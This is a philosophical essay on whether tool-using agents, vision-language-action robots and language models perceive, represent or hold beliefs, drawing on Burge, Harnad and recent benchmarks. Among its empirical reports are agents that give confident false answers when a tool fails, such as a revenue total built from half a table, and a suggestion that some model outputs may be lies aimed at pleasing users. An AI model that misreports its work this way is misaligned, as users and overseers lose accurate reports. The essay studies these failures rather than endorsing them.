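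Philosophers of science disagree about how far instruments extend observation. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that we observe only what unaided senses could detect. On his view, the moons of Jupiter count as observable because a traveller could see them up close, but a particle that leaves a track in a cloud chamber does not. Ian Hacking replied in 1981 that people learn to see through a microscope by using it, and have good reason to trust what they see when microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles show the same structure.

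Van Fraassen's view excludes the agent, which has no unaided senses. Hacking's is less strict, but a microscopist still works from an image and has to tell the specimen from a speck on the lens. Someone with a cochlear implant hears even though the device filters sound before it reaches the nerve, because her brain still has to recognise a voice as the same from across the room and from close by. If the implant instead sent her the message "your daughter is calling", she would know about the call without hearing it, and most tool outputs resemble that message.

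Some agents do have to work out a hidden cause for themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents diagnosed a simulated appliance. When the heating element had failed, they first guessed that the thermostat was stuck off about 38% of the time. When the thermostat was stuck off, they first guessed that the heating element had failed about 46% of the time. The initial evidence underdetermines the fault, and agents can resolve this with further tests. But when a repairer does the same, we say that she worked out what was broken, not that she saw it.

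### Three formats and one stuck sensor

Suppose three sensors measure the temperature of a 21 °C room, each in a different unit. A heater then warms the room to 34 °C, but the Celsius sensor sticks.

| Room | Celsius sensor | Fahrenheit sensor | Kelvin sensor | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 21.0 | 69.8 | 294.15 | 21.0 °C | 21.0 °C |
| 34 °C | 21.0 | 93.2 | 307.15 | 29.7 °C | 34.0 °C |

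An agent with something like a constancy would have one internal estimate of the room's temperature. While the room is at 21 °C, the estimate would be the same whichever reading arrived. It would then rise to 34 °C even though the Celsius input hadn't changed.

Averaging fails this test because it gives a temperature that no sensor reported. Taking the middle value passes, but it would fail if the other two sensors shared a faulty power supply. A better agent would also notice that the Celsius reading hasn't changed by even a tenth of a degree, even though the heater has been on for an hour. It would also consider that the Celsius sensor might be working properly in a cold corner.

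Language models are only fairly good at treating different formats of a quantity as equivalent. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) gave five open models 3,600 word problems and rewrote the quantities in equivalent forms, such as 2 m and 200 cm. The models solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the standard versions, but solved every version of a problem only 84.8% to 98.1% of the time. Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the units changed, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten.

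Evidence from inside the models is less encouraging. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If a model converted both to one scale, the converted lengths should predict which answer it prefers. For one small Qwen model, the converted lengths explained only 3.5% of the variation in its preference in close cases, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Changing the internal states for these cues also shifted the answers as predicted.

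So an agent built on such a model may have no single state that "21.0 C" and "69.8 F" both produce, though the study covered only length and mass. The agent could still write out the conversion correctly, but that would be a calculation, like the surveyor's calculation of a tower's height.

### What agents do with wrong outputs

In experiments, models have mostly done badly at discounting faulty sources. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that used a web search, another language model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. The researchers replaced the relevant part of each result with a plausible error and counted how often the error reached the final answer.

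| Tool | Adopted the error | Adopted it on items the model gets right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of the behaviour in the first column is reasonable, because a model asked who governs Germany should usually rely on a search result over its memory. The behaviour in the second column is harder to excuse. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading doctored results. On a smaller set of search questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted the error about half the time.

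Agents are much more likely to recognize a failed tool call when it comes with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. An instruction to check each result made no difference in the two models that received it.

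*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found the same contrast in 2,100 runs with four agents. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident false answer. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system refused access to a file, only 15.3% ended that way, and in 78.1% the agent admitted failure or gave no result.

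Often a single result can't reveal the fault, just as 80 units of light can't reveal a surface's shade. Suppose a catalogue holds 400 samples, 150 of them frozen, and its software ignores the word "frozen" in a query. A search for frozen samples returns 400, which looks fine. A search for samples that are *not* frozen also returns 400. The two counts can't both be right, because they add up to 800 in a catalogue of 400. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built a check on this principle and tested how seven open models responded to its results.

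| What happened after the check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% |
| It received a warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Outside software withheld the number | 1.7% |

The warnings lowered the agents' stated confidence from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, but the agents usually reported the number anyway. Permission to abstain accounted for most of the difference, so the agents could use the evidence but didn't by default. Three frontier models gave wrong answers 70.2% of the time without the check, so the weakness isn't limited to small models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long tasks that failed. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure showed, and agents acted on it in 7.

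Faulty tools can also turn an agent's correct answers into wrong ones. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted tool results lowered accuracy in mathematics from 100% to 81.5% for a Claude Sonnet model and to 72.4% for a Haiku model. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which a vision-language agent had the right answer about an image and then received a wrong tool output. In 43 of them, the agent's answer became wrong. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading feedback could do worse than agents given no feedback.

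### Stale readings and old knowledge

A correct tool output can become wrong before the agent uses it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed files immediately after an agent had read them. Three recent models answered 15, 20 and 24 of 40 questions correctly, compared with all 40 when nothing changed. A notice that the file had been modified raised the scores only to between 23 and 31, although the agents could have reread the file.

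Someone watching a thermometer sees the needle move, but an agent that gets the temperature from a tool learns that the room has warmed only if it makes another call or another program sends it an update. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) classes database queries and code execution as actions that developers add to a language model, separately from image and audio input. This classification seems right for most tools. It also means that the agent meets Cojocariu's demand for coupling, a state that changes when its object does, only as often as it calls the tool.

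Dates in tool outputs can help, if the agent uses them. In one test in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a tool answered a question about India's current population with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, and included the year. Three of five agents presented the 2011 figure as current. The other two gave a figure of about 1.43 billion from 2024.

Retrieved text can conflict with what a model learned in training, and models sometimes accept the text when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. *HealthContradict* (2025) found both errors on medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer in 58.7% of cases after reading misleading text, and kept a wrong answer in 66.5% after reading correct text. For a version trained for medicine, the rates were lower, at 31.9% and 38.3%. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models rely more on what they learned in training when the contradicting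 passage is less plausible. An agent needs that tendency to dismiss a reading of 340 °C in an office, but it doesn't help the agent detect a sensor stuck at 21 °C, because that reading is plausible.

### Perception, testimony or inference

On one view, the agent perceives the room through the sensor. On another, it accepts the reading the way people accept what others tell them. On a third, it treats the reading as evidence and infers the temperature. These views predict different behaviour when the sensors indicate 34 °C.

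| Observation | View it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the agent, falsely, that the room is at 21 °C, and its internal estimate stays at 34 °C even if its answer changes | Perception | Human illusions survive contrary knowledge in the same way |
| The agent gives "34" less weight when a guest known for practical jokes reports it | Testimony | Honesty matters only if there is a speaker |
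| The agent gives each source the weight its past errors justify, whether it is a person or a device | Inference | Only the source's reliability as evidence matters |

Nobody seems to have run the first test with a thermometer, but Yang and colleagues' data contain something close to it. People who know the Müller-Lyer illusion correctly say that the lines are equal, even though they look unequal. Two Qwen models did the reverse, often giving the wrong answer after writing down the right one. When they reported a corrupted sum, their written reasoning had mentioned a conflict at least 87.9% of the time and the correct value at least 64.2% of the time. This pattern looks more like deference than an illusion.

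Yang and colleagues probed the activity of three open models and could tell corrupted arithmetic from correct arithmetic almost perfectly. That alone doesn't show that the models can use the difference. But pushing the activity in the direction that marked corruption generally made the models adopt fewer errors, so they seem to have a usable signal that they mostly don't act on.

Testimony is a good model for agents' default acceptance of what they read. Agents accept what others say, as Burge's principle allows, but the ignored warnings show that they neglect its exception for stronger contrary reasons. Their acceptance can also depend on the apparent source. Six models adopted a wrong calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from their own tool, but only 1.8% of the time when a user supplied it, though the setups also differed in other ways, including whether the model could call the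 tool. For web search, the source made little difference, and labelling results as low rather than high reliability reduced adoption only from 74.9% to 70.3%.

Retrieved documents are testimony, because an author wrote them. A thermometer reading is evidence rather than testimony, because a thermometer has no beliefs and can't be sincere. An agent that uses the reading well infers the temperature from it. Current agents often infer poorly because they treat such readings as if a trusted speaker had vouched for them, but this doesn't make them perceivers.

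An agent that reads tool outputs could represent a room's temperature without perceiving it. Someone who infers the temperature from a dial can have an accurate belief about the room, and so could an agent if its estimate tracks the room's temperature across formats, stays accurate when a sensor sticks, and guides what the agent does. Only the individual reading of the criterion would also require the agent to perceive something.

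An agent would be a better candidate for perception if it received the unprocessed signals, such as the resistance of the platinum and of the cable, and its internal estimate stayed at 21 °C when someone swapped the cable. The closest experiment suggests that ordinary language models are far from this. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four models figures from motion sensors that conflicted with a user's claim, such as figures indicating walking when the user claimed to be sitting. The models' answers agreed with the sensors at most 1.6% of the time.

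Zhang and colleagues interpret this as misplaced trust in users, but the models may not have understood the figures. Across all the kinds of sensor data in the study, accuracy without any conflicting claim was 28.6% to 40.5%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. When someone had already turned the signal into a statement about the heart, such as "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm", one small model followed the sensors 55% of the time and the user 15%.

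## Judging robots controlled by vision-language-action models

Most tool-using agents read values that another system has already worked out, such as "21.0 C". A robot usually receives camera images and the angles of its own joints, and it has to reach a bowl 40 cm away without being given the distance. A *vision-language-action model* turns those images and an instruction into motor commands.

### From the camera to the motors and back

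Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a current model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters and works in a loop:

1. The robot's cameras supply images, including some from the last few moments, and its joints report their angles.
2. An image encoder turns the images into vectors.
3. A vision-language model combines those vectors with a prompt such as "open the fridge door".
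4. A smaller network, the *action expert*, uses the activity of the vision-language model to produce an *action chunk*, a short sequence of motor commands. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a movement.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk. The scene has now changed, and the loop starts again with new images.

The encoder and the vision-language model come from Gemma 3, which Google had already trained, so the robot starts out with a good deal of general knowledge about fridges and doors. Physical Intelligence then trains the system on recordings of robots at work. Many are demonstrations by people, but the data also include robots' own attempts, failures among them, as well as videos of people doing tasks and material from the web. Training raises

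log *P*(next movements | recent images and joint angles, prompt)

This is next-token training with movements in place of words. To stop the model from copying bad episodes, the developers label every episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they ask for a fast, good episode.

Unlike most captions, the recordings push a model to represent distance, because a demonstrator's hand has to travel 40 cm to reach a bowl 40 cm away. The vision-language model also learns to predict these movements, as tokens, so training pushes both it and the action expert to represent distance.

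Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the general approach in 2023. It built on existing vision-language models and output its movements as tokens, without a separate action expert. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the company's newest model of this kind in November 2026.

### Which of a robot's advantages the criterion requires

A robot is in current causal contact with particular objects, its sensory stimulation changes as it moves, and its errors have consequences. Only the causal contact is clearly necessary for perceiving a particular bowl, because on Burge's view the bowl has to cause the perception. But a vision-language model with a live camera and no arm also has that contact.

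A constancy needs stimulation that varies, but the perceiver needn't cause the variation. A cloud passing in front of the sun can cause it. Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, quotes Burge's example of a creature that wakes and perceives a colour or shape. If the colour or shape is the right one, the creature opens its mouth to let in nutrients flowing by, then goes back to sleep. Burge allows that such a creature could perceive, although it never walks round anything.

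Burge thinks that perception has to be available for some use. As Gross explains, the use helps determine what the perception is about by connecting it with what the animal needs and does. But an emotion, a blush, or a deer's freezing in headlights counts as a use, so a robot needs much less than an arm to meet this requirement. The arm does help with one problem. Burge's rule that perceptions are about things that matter to an animal's activities seemed to favour text as the subject matter of a text-only model, which handles only text. A robot handles bowls, so the same rule favours bowls over patterns on its camera's sensor.

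Other philosophers think action matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, everyone agrees that moving helps us perceive, for example by giving us a better view, but action-based theories add that perceiving partly *consists* in a relation to action. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, illustrates the view he opposes with a photographer who carries a camera to a good spot. Carrying the camera makes the photograph possible but isn't part of it. Noë himself thinks that seeing a plate as round involves a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if one moved.

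If Noë is right, a robot's recordings of movement paired with images give it an advantage that captioned photographs can't, but if Burge is right, the recordings are only a good way to acquire constancies. An assessor doesn't need to decide who is right, because either way the robot has to keep track of the bowl when the view changes.

Burge holds that the function of perception is to represent things accurately, whatever the consequences. A robot's mistakes would matter on Adams and Maher's stricter view, which requires that a system be able to respond to its own inaccuracy. If the gripper misses the bowl, the next image shows the bowl still on the table, and the robot can try again.

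### Two bowls at one pixel

The constancy a robot most needs for grasping is what Burge calls location constancy. Barcellos's *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”* (2026), a Portuguese translation of one of Burge's lectures, explains it as the capacity to represent something as being at a certain distance and direction under different kinds of stimulation.

Suppose a camera looks down on a table, and 10 pixels in its image correspond to 1 cm. During training the robot's base is always at pixel 100 and the bowl at pixel 500, so the bowl is 40 cm from the base. Now compare two changes:

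| Scene | Bowl in image | Base in image | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pixel 500 | Pixel 100 | 40 cm |
| Someone moves the bowl | Pixel 400 | Pixel 100 | 30 cm |
| Someone shifts the camera | Pixel 400 | Pixel 0 | 40 cm |

The bowl is at pixel 400 in both new scenes, but at different distances. As with the white card in the lightness example, the rest of the scene can resolve the ambiguity, because subtracting the base's position from the bowl's gives the right distance every time. Four kinds of controller would behave differently:

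| Controller | Bowl moves to 30 cm | Only the camera moves |
|---|---|---|
| Replays a memorised movement | Reaches 40 cm and misses | Reaches 40 cm and succeeds |
| Converts the bowl's pixel at a fixed rate | Reaches 30 cm and succeeds | Reaches 30 cm and misses |
| Compares the bowl with the base | Reaches 30 cm and succeeds | Reaches 40 cm and succeeds |
| Compares them, but grips badly | Reaches 30 cm and drops the bowl | Reaches 40 cm and drops the bowl |

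A robot that ignored its camera would pass the shifted-camera test, so passing is evidence of location constancy only if the robot also succeeds when the bowl moves.

### Changing the view and keeping the task

The best-known tests of this kind use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks the same and varied seven things, including the camera, the lighting, the background and the arm's starting pose. It reports that success fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes.

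The figure is accurate for some models and some changes. The average success rate across the ten models in their main table was 90.6% on the original tasks, 28.5% with a different camera position, 30.5% with a different starting pose, 61.0% with different lighting and 67.5% with a different background. OpenVLA-OFT still had a success rate of 59.7% when the camera moved.

Calling these changes "modest" is debatable, because they included moving the camera up to twice as far away and rotating it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. Such large changes are an advantage in a constancy test.

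Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) gives these success rates, in per cent, on the final version of the benchmark:

| Model | Original tasks | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA (2025) | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| π0, run again | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 89.3 | 84.1 |
| X-VLA (2025) | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 | 96.0 |
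| π0.5 (2025) | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 |

The two rows for π0 show that its score with a moved camera rose from 13.8% in the first run to 61.0% in the second. A low score may therefore reflect how someone prepared or ran a model rather than what its design can do.

π0.5 loses nothing when the lighting changes and about 20 points when the camera or the starting pose does. Over all seven kinds of change it averages 85.7%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% for another recent model, ABot-M0, which had no additional training for the altered tasks. That matters because practice on altered scenes can raise a score without showing that the model copes with unfamiliar ones.

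*ΔWAM* introduces a model that scores 87.8% overall, against 51.5% for Fast-WAM, the earlier system whose design it follows. Both models learn to predict a movement and the video that follows it. The newer model's training gives extra weight to the parts of the future that depend on what the robot does. To find those parts, the researchers had another network predict what would happen after eight slightly different versions of each recorded movement.

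The model improved after learning more about how its movements change the scene, a result Noë might welcome. But the new system also trained on 100 hours of robot video and predicted changes to the scene instead of the whole scene, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning this. Even if it did, it would show only that learning about action helps a system acquire constancies.

### What a failed grasp is evidence of

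When a robot misses the bowl, it may have lost track of the bowl's position, repeated a memorised movement, or tracked the bowl correctly but moved badly. Fei and colleagues ran further tests that help distinguish these explanations.

When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero, so the models were not replaying movements blindly. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to several models, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where objects usually are.

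One possibility fits all the results, which is that the controller makes a familiar movement when the picture is familiar and a poor one when it isn't. Such a controller depends on its camera but has no location constancy. Pure replay can't explain the failures with a moved camera, because the old movement was still the right one. A good fixed conversion from pixels to distance can't explain the failures with a moved object, because it would have given the object's new location.

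In another test, the researchers changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The models failed to use the words of the instruction, but this doesn't show that the robot had lost track of the soup or the sauce.

Changing the arm's starting pose is the best test for a weak controller, because the arm must find a new route to a bowl that hasn't moved. However, this also changes the view from any camera mounted on the arm. X-VLA succeeded 89.7% of the time from unfamiliar poses but only 23.4% with a moved camera. Since it can reach the bowl from new starting points, its controller isn't generally weak, and its failures with a moved camera probably come from trouble locating objects.

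A retrained version of OpenVLA-OFT had the opposite pattern. After Fei and colleagues trained it on more than 20,000 successful episodes with varied conditions, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started from new poses.

Even the 92.8% may partly reflect an input that barely changed, rather than constancy. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, and the test moves only the external camera, so the wrist camera's view of the bowl stays much the same. In the original experiments, when the external camera was moved, the version with a wrist camera scored 59.7% and a version without one scored 16.8%.

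With a wrist camera, the robot could also use a simpler strategy, steering so that the bowl stays in the centre of the image and keeps growing, and then closing the gripper. Salmon do something similar. Gross describes how a salmon swings its head from side to side, samples the chemicals in the water, and turns towards the stronger trace. It holds its course through many changes in its surroundings, but Burge denies that this is a *perceptual* constancy. The sampling and its link to the muscles fully explain the behaviour, without any state that represents the breeding ground's location.

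This example shows a limit of the criterion. According to Gross, Burge stresses that constancies can't settle disputed cases, because distinguishing perceptual constancies from others already requires the notion of representation. For a robot, the practical question is whether the best explanation of its successes and failures has to mention an estimate of the bowl's location. The explanation doesn't need one if the rule "keep the bowl in the centre" predicts every success and failure.

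To test whether a robot has stored an estimate of a bowl's location or is only steering by the current image, a researcher could cover the bowl after the robot's camera has captured it clearly, shift the arm, and see where the gripper goes. The arm would still head for the bowl if it were guided by a stored estimate. The researcher could then probe the model's activity for that estimate, change it by 10 cm, and check whether the gripper lands 10 cm away.

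The bowls in LIBERO-Plus are simulated, so a good score can show that a model has the capacity to track a bowl, but no physical bowl caused its input. The same controller would have to pass with real cameras and dishes before anyone could say that it perceives the dishes.

### Harnad's requirement and the case against it

Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, thinks a robot body is essential for words to have meaning. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A system passes the first if its use of language is indistinguishable from a person's, and the second if the way it interacts with things in the world is indistinguishable too. He argues that language models pass the first by cheating, because they exploit a vast store of text written by people whose words were already grounded.

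On Harnad's account, *direct grounding* means learning categories by trial and error. Someone learns which mushrooms are edible by picking them, getting some wrong, and finding out what distinguishes the two kinds. Besides sensory input, the learner needs to do the right thing with the right kind of thing and receive correction. After learning perhaps 1,000 words this way, a person can in principle learn the rest from definitions. Harnad allows that an ungrounded language model could supply those definitions to a grounded learner.

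Current robots satisfy this only in part. π0.7 handles real objects, but most of its vocabulary comes from a model trained on web data, so it had the words before it handled the objects. Much of its training consists of imitating people's successes, though it also includes robots' failed attempts, with the mistakes labeled. It fails the second test because no one would mistake its overall abilities for a person's.

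Harnad requires action because it brings correction. That is a good reason to want correction, but a body isn't the only source of it. A child who points at a fox, says "dog" and hears "no" has learned something about foxes without handling one. Harnad's claim is also about words, so it doesn't conflict with Burge's view that a nearly motionless creature could perceive a colour.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. To show that it isn't sufficient, they cite SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model divided an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller carried them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so using it with a robot didn't change the history of its states or add to their connection with the world.

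This seems right about the language model, though the whole robot might still perceive through its other parts. The design is also still in use. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a competition for simulated household robots that used an agent built on GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent could solve some tasks that the team's own vision-language-action model could not. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, that success doesn't show that Astra's states are better grounded than the other model's, because grounding depends on what training selected the states for.

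The case against necessity is less secure, because it relies on their argument that fine-tuning can ground a text-only model, and the raters who guide fine-tuning may reward a popular mistake. They accept that robot training can add something. Training RT-2 and its successors favours internal states that help the robot manipulate objects, which plausibly gives those states the function of tracking the objects.

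The training formula for π0.7 compares the model's movements with recorded ones and contains no term for the bowl. But the recordings are less prone to error than a rater's verdict. A demonstrator who misjudges the bowl's position by 10 cm closes the gripper on air, and the episode goes into the data as a failure or not at all. Training that favours successful grasps therefore favours states that track the bowl's actual position, even if the demonstrator first misjudged it.

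## Deciding when to attribute beliefs to an AI system

A robot could perceive a bowl without believing anything about it. Even in people, perception can conflict with belief, as when the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to someone who believes they are equal. So showing that a system represents the world doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. Whether a system that represents nothing could still have beliefs depends on what a belief is.

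### What a belief has to be

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended *representationalism*. On this theory, a system believes that Stanley's longest days are in December only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right role in the system's inferences and actions. A model that represents nothing in the world therefore has no literal beliefs about the world, according to the theory. Representing something isn't enough for believing it, because a novelist can imagine that Stanley's longest days are in June without believing it.

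*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. *Interpretationists*, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that for interpretationists, a system's internal states aren't directly relevant to whether it has beliefs. An assessor who accepts this view can attribute beliefs without settling the constancy threshold.

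Interpretationists have to attribute beliefs and desires together. Suppose an agent books a trip to Stanley:

| | Wants long days | Wants short days |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the longest days are in December | Books December | Books June |
| Believes the longest days are in June | Books June | Books December |

A single December booking fits two of the four combinations of belief and goal. If the user's request fixes the goal, two requests with opposite goals are enough to reveal the belief. An agent that books December for a birdwatcher who wants long days, and June for an astronomer who wants long nights, behaves as if the longest days are in December. If it books December for both, it may only have a habit of booking December.

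A defender of the threshold can object that the interpreter supplies the subject matter. When a chatbot reads that the Seine has flooded and recommends another route, we could attribute to it a belief about the river and a wish to keep the user dry, or a belief about what the message says and a wish to write a suitable reply. Both explanations predict the same recommendation. But suppose an agent then checks a river gauge, finds that the water has fallen, and restores the original route. The message is unchanged, so a belief about the river explains the new recommendation better.

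Lederman and Mahowald's solution to the problem of coined names relies on interpretationism. One of their examples, as Millière and Buckner report, is a model that names the parts of a picture it has drawn with typed characters. A defender of the threshold would reply that attributing to the model an intention to name a part assumes the disputed theory of belief. This reply is weaker when the model names part of a text picture, which it handles directly, than it would be if the model named a river.

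Cappelen and Dever go further. They start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions, and argue that answering presupposes a whole network of beliefs and intentions. The defender can point out that a departure board also answers the question of when a train leaves. The two sides disagree about whether a chatbot answers in the sense that requires beliefs.

### The case from internal representation

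Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from rival theories of representation: an internal state should carry information, help cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a selection process. They think language models meet all five, and Othello-GPT is their main example. They also give three replies to the objection that text-only models have no senses.

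The first is that the causal link can be indirect. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows. They argue that the reading can therefore represent the storm, although neither caused the other.

The second is that a model could form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences that a hidden process had generated. Suppose, for a simple case, that someone secretly picks one of two coins and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. After two heads, an ideal observer gives coin A a probability of

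0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99

Shai and colleagues found that the geometry of the networks' internal activity matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process.

Their third reply is that the objection is fragile, because similar networks can take images as well as text.

A defender of the threshold has an answer to each. A barometer has no constancy, so by Burge's standard it only registers pressure. Shai and colleagues' result falls short because a state that tracks "the process that usually gives heads" fits any physical process with the same probabilities. And the defender can agree that some models with cameras perceive, since this doesn't show that models without cameras meet the threshold.

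These answers show that Goldstein and Levinstein haven't refuted Burge, who denies that information and selection are sufficient for representation. The answers don't show that text-only models represent nothing, because that conclusion requires the individual reading, which has the least support of the three.

### Whether models have stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that models have the dispositions to act that belief also requires. They don't think producing only text is a barrier, because a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder.

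Coding agents are better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications:

- **Borrowed goals.** The user's prompt sets the agent's objectives.
- **No lasting memory.** Each session starts from nothing, so beliefs don't accumulate.
- **Competing influences.** Training, developers' instructions and users' requests all shape what the agent does, perhaps without any unified set of goals.

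The first two seem weak. A travel agent who plans someone else's holiday still has beliefs about trains, and so does a person with amnesia. The third is more serious because it leads to the problem that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the greatest threat to attributing beliefs.

They suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied outputs, in which case some of the variation reflects lying rather than a lack of belief.

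The first reply allows behaviour to vary between conversations but not within one. Suppose a researcher gives a model five tasks that depend on Stanley's hemisphere, such as choosing a month for long days and predicting the direction of the noon sun, and it gets each one right in 90% of conversations. If five separate habits produce the answers, all five will be right in only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of conversations. If a single belief produces them, they will all be right together in about 90% and all wrong together in about 10%. The average score is 90% either way, so the researcher has to look at how the errors cluster.

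The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state must also be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence to count as a belief. A model's weights don't change in ordinary use, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that its activity does, because models learn from examples and corrections in the prompt. On their account, a model could have temporary beliefs in its activity even if the information stored in its weights is too rigid to count as belief.

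Someone who holds the individual reading would find all this insufficient, because a text-only model with perfectly stable dispositions still wouldn't perceive anything. On that reading, its stability would be evidence of reliable engineering, not of belief.

### What to say below the threshold

Suppose a chatbot writes "Stanley's longest days are in December", and an assessor thinks the chatbot falls below the threshold or can't tell whether it does. The assessor can still use three weaker descriptions.

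| Description | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model carries information about Stanley's hemisphere | A probe reads the hemisphere correctly for towns outside the probe's training set | Whether the model uses the information |
| The sentence is true, with a meaning inherited from human writers | The words follow ordinary usage, and readers who take them that way learn something true | Whether any internal state represents Stanley |
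| "It thinks the longest days are in December" is useful shorthand | Attributing the belief predicts behaviour in new tasks better than a list of past answers does | Whether the model literally has the belief |

Each of these can hold without the others. A half-trained model might carry the information but write nonsense. A crude program that swaps names in old sentences might print a true sentence without having any internal state for which hemisphere Stanley is in. It is useful to say that a chess program thinks its queen is in danger, even though the program has learned nothing from human writers.

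The third description is the hardest to keep separate from literal belief. Millière and Buckner call it a fictionalist stance, in which people pretend that the model has attitudes to make conversation easier. An interpretationist would accept the same evidence but deny that anyone is pretending. More behavioural tests can't resolve this, because the two sides agree about what the model will do and disagree about whether a belief is anything more than a good explanation of behaviour. Chalmers proposes a middle course of looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs but lack some features of human ones.

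### Verdicts on five kinds of system

The table applies the three readings to the main kinds of system. Its verdicts concern objective representation, which representationalists require for belief.

| System | Narrow reading | Lineage reading | Individual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Open. It has no sensory states to judge, so probes and interventions have to supply the evidence. | Not excluded. Perceivers wrote its training text, but that alone doesn't give its states content. | Excluded, unless handling tokens counts as perceiving. |
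| Model doing mathematics | Open, with good prospects. Thoughts about numbers aren't sensory, and proof checkers reward valid reasoning. | Hard to apply. Perceivers wrote the textbooks, but nobody has perceived a number. | Excluded if it has no senses, although human senses don't reach numbers either. |
| Vision-language model | Depends on the property. It qualifies for size, for example, if a state follows real size and the model uses it. | Not excluded. It may perceive for itself, and people wrote its captions. | Not excluded if it has a constancy and a real scene causes its input. |
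| Tool-using agent | Open. A reading such as "21.0 C" calls for inference, so the test is whether the agent's estimate follows the room. | Not excluded. Perceivers wrote its training text and built its instruments. | Excluded if it receives only finished readings, because the thermometer has already recovered the temperature. |
| Robot | Depends on the property. It qualifies for location if a stored estimate follows the bowl when the view changes. | Not excluded. It may perceive for itself, and its demonstrators saw the bowls. | The best candidate, provided that it passes with real objects. |

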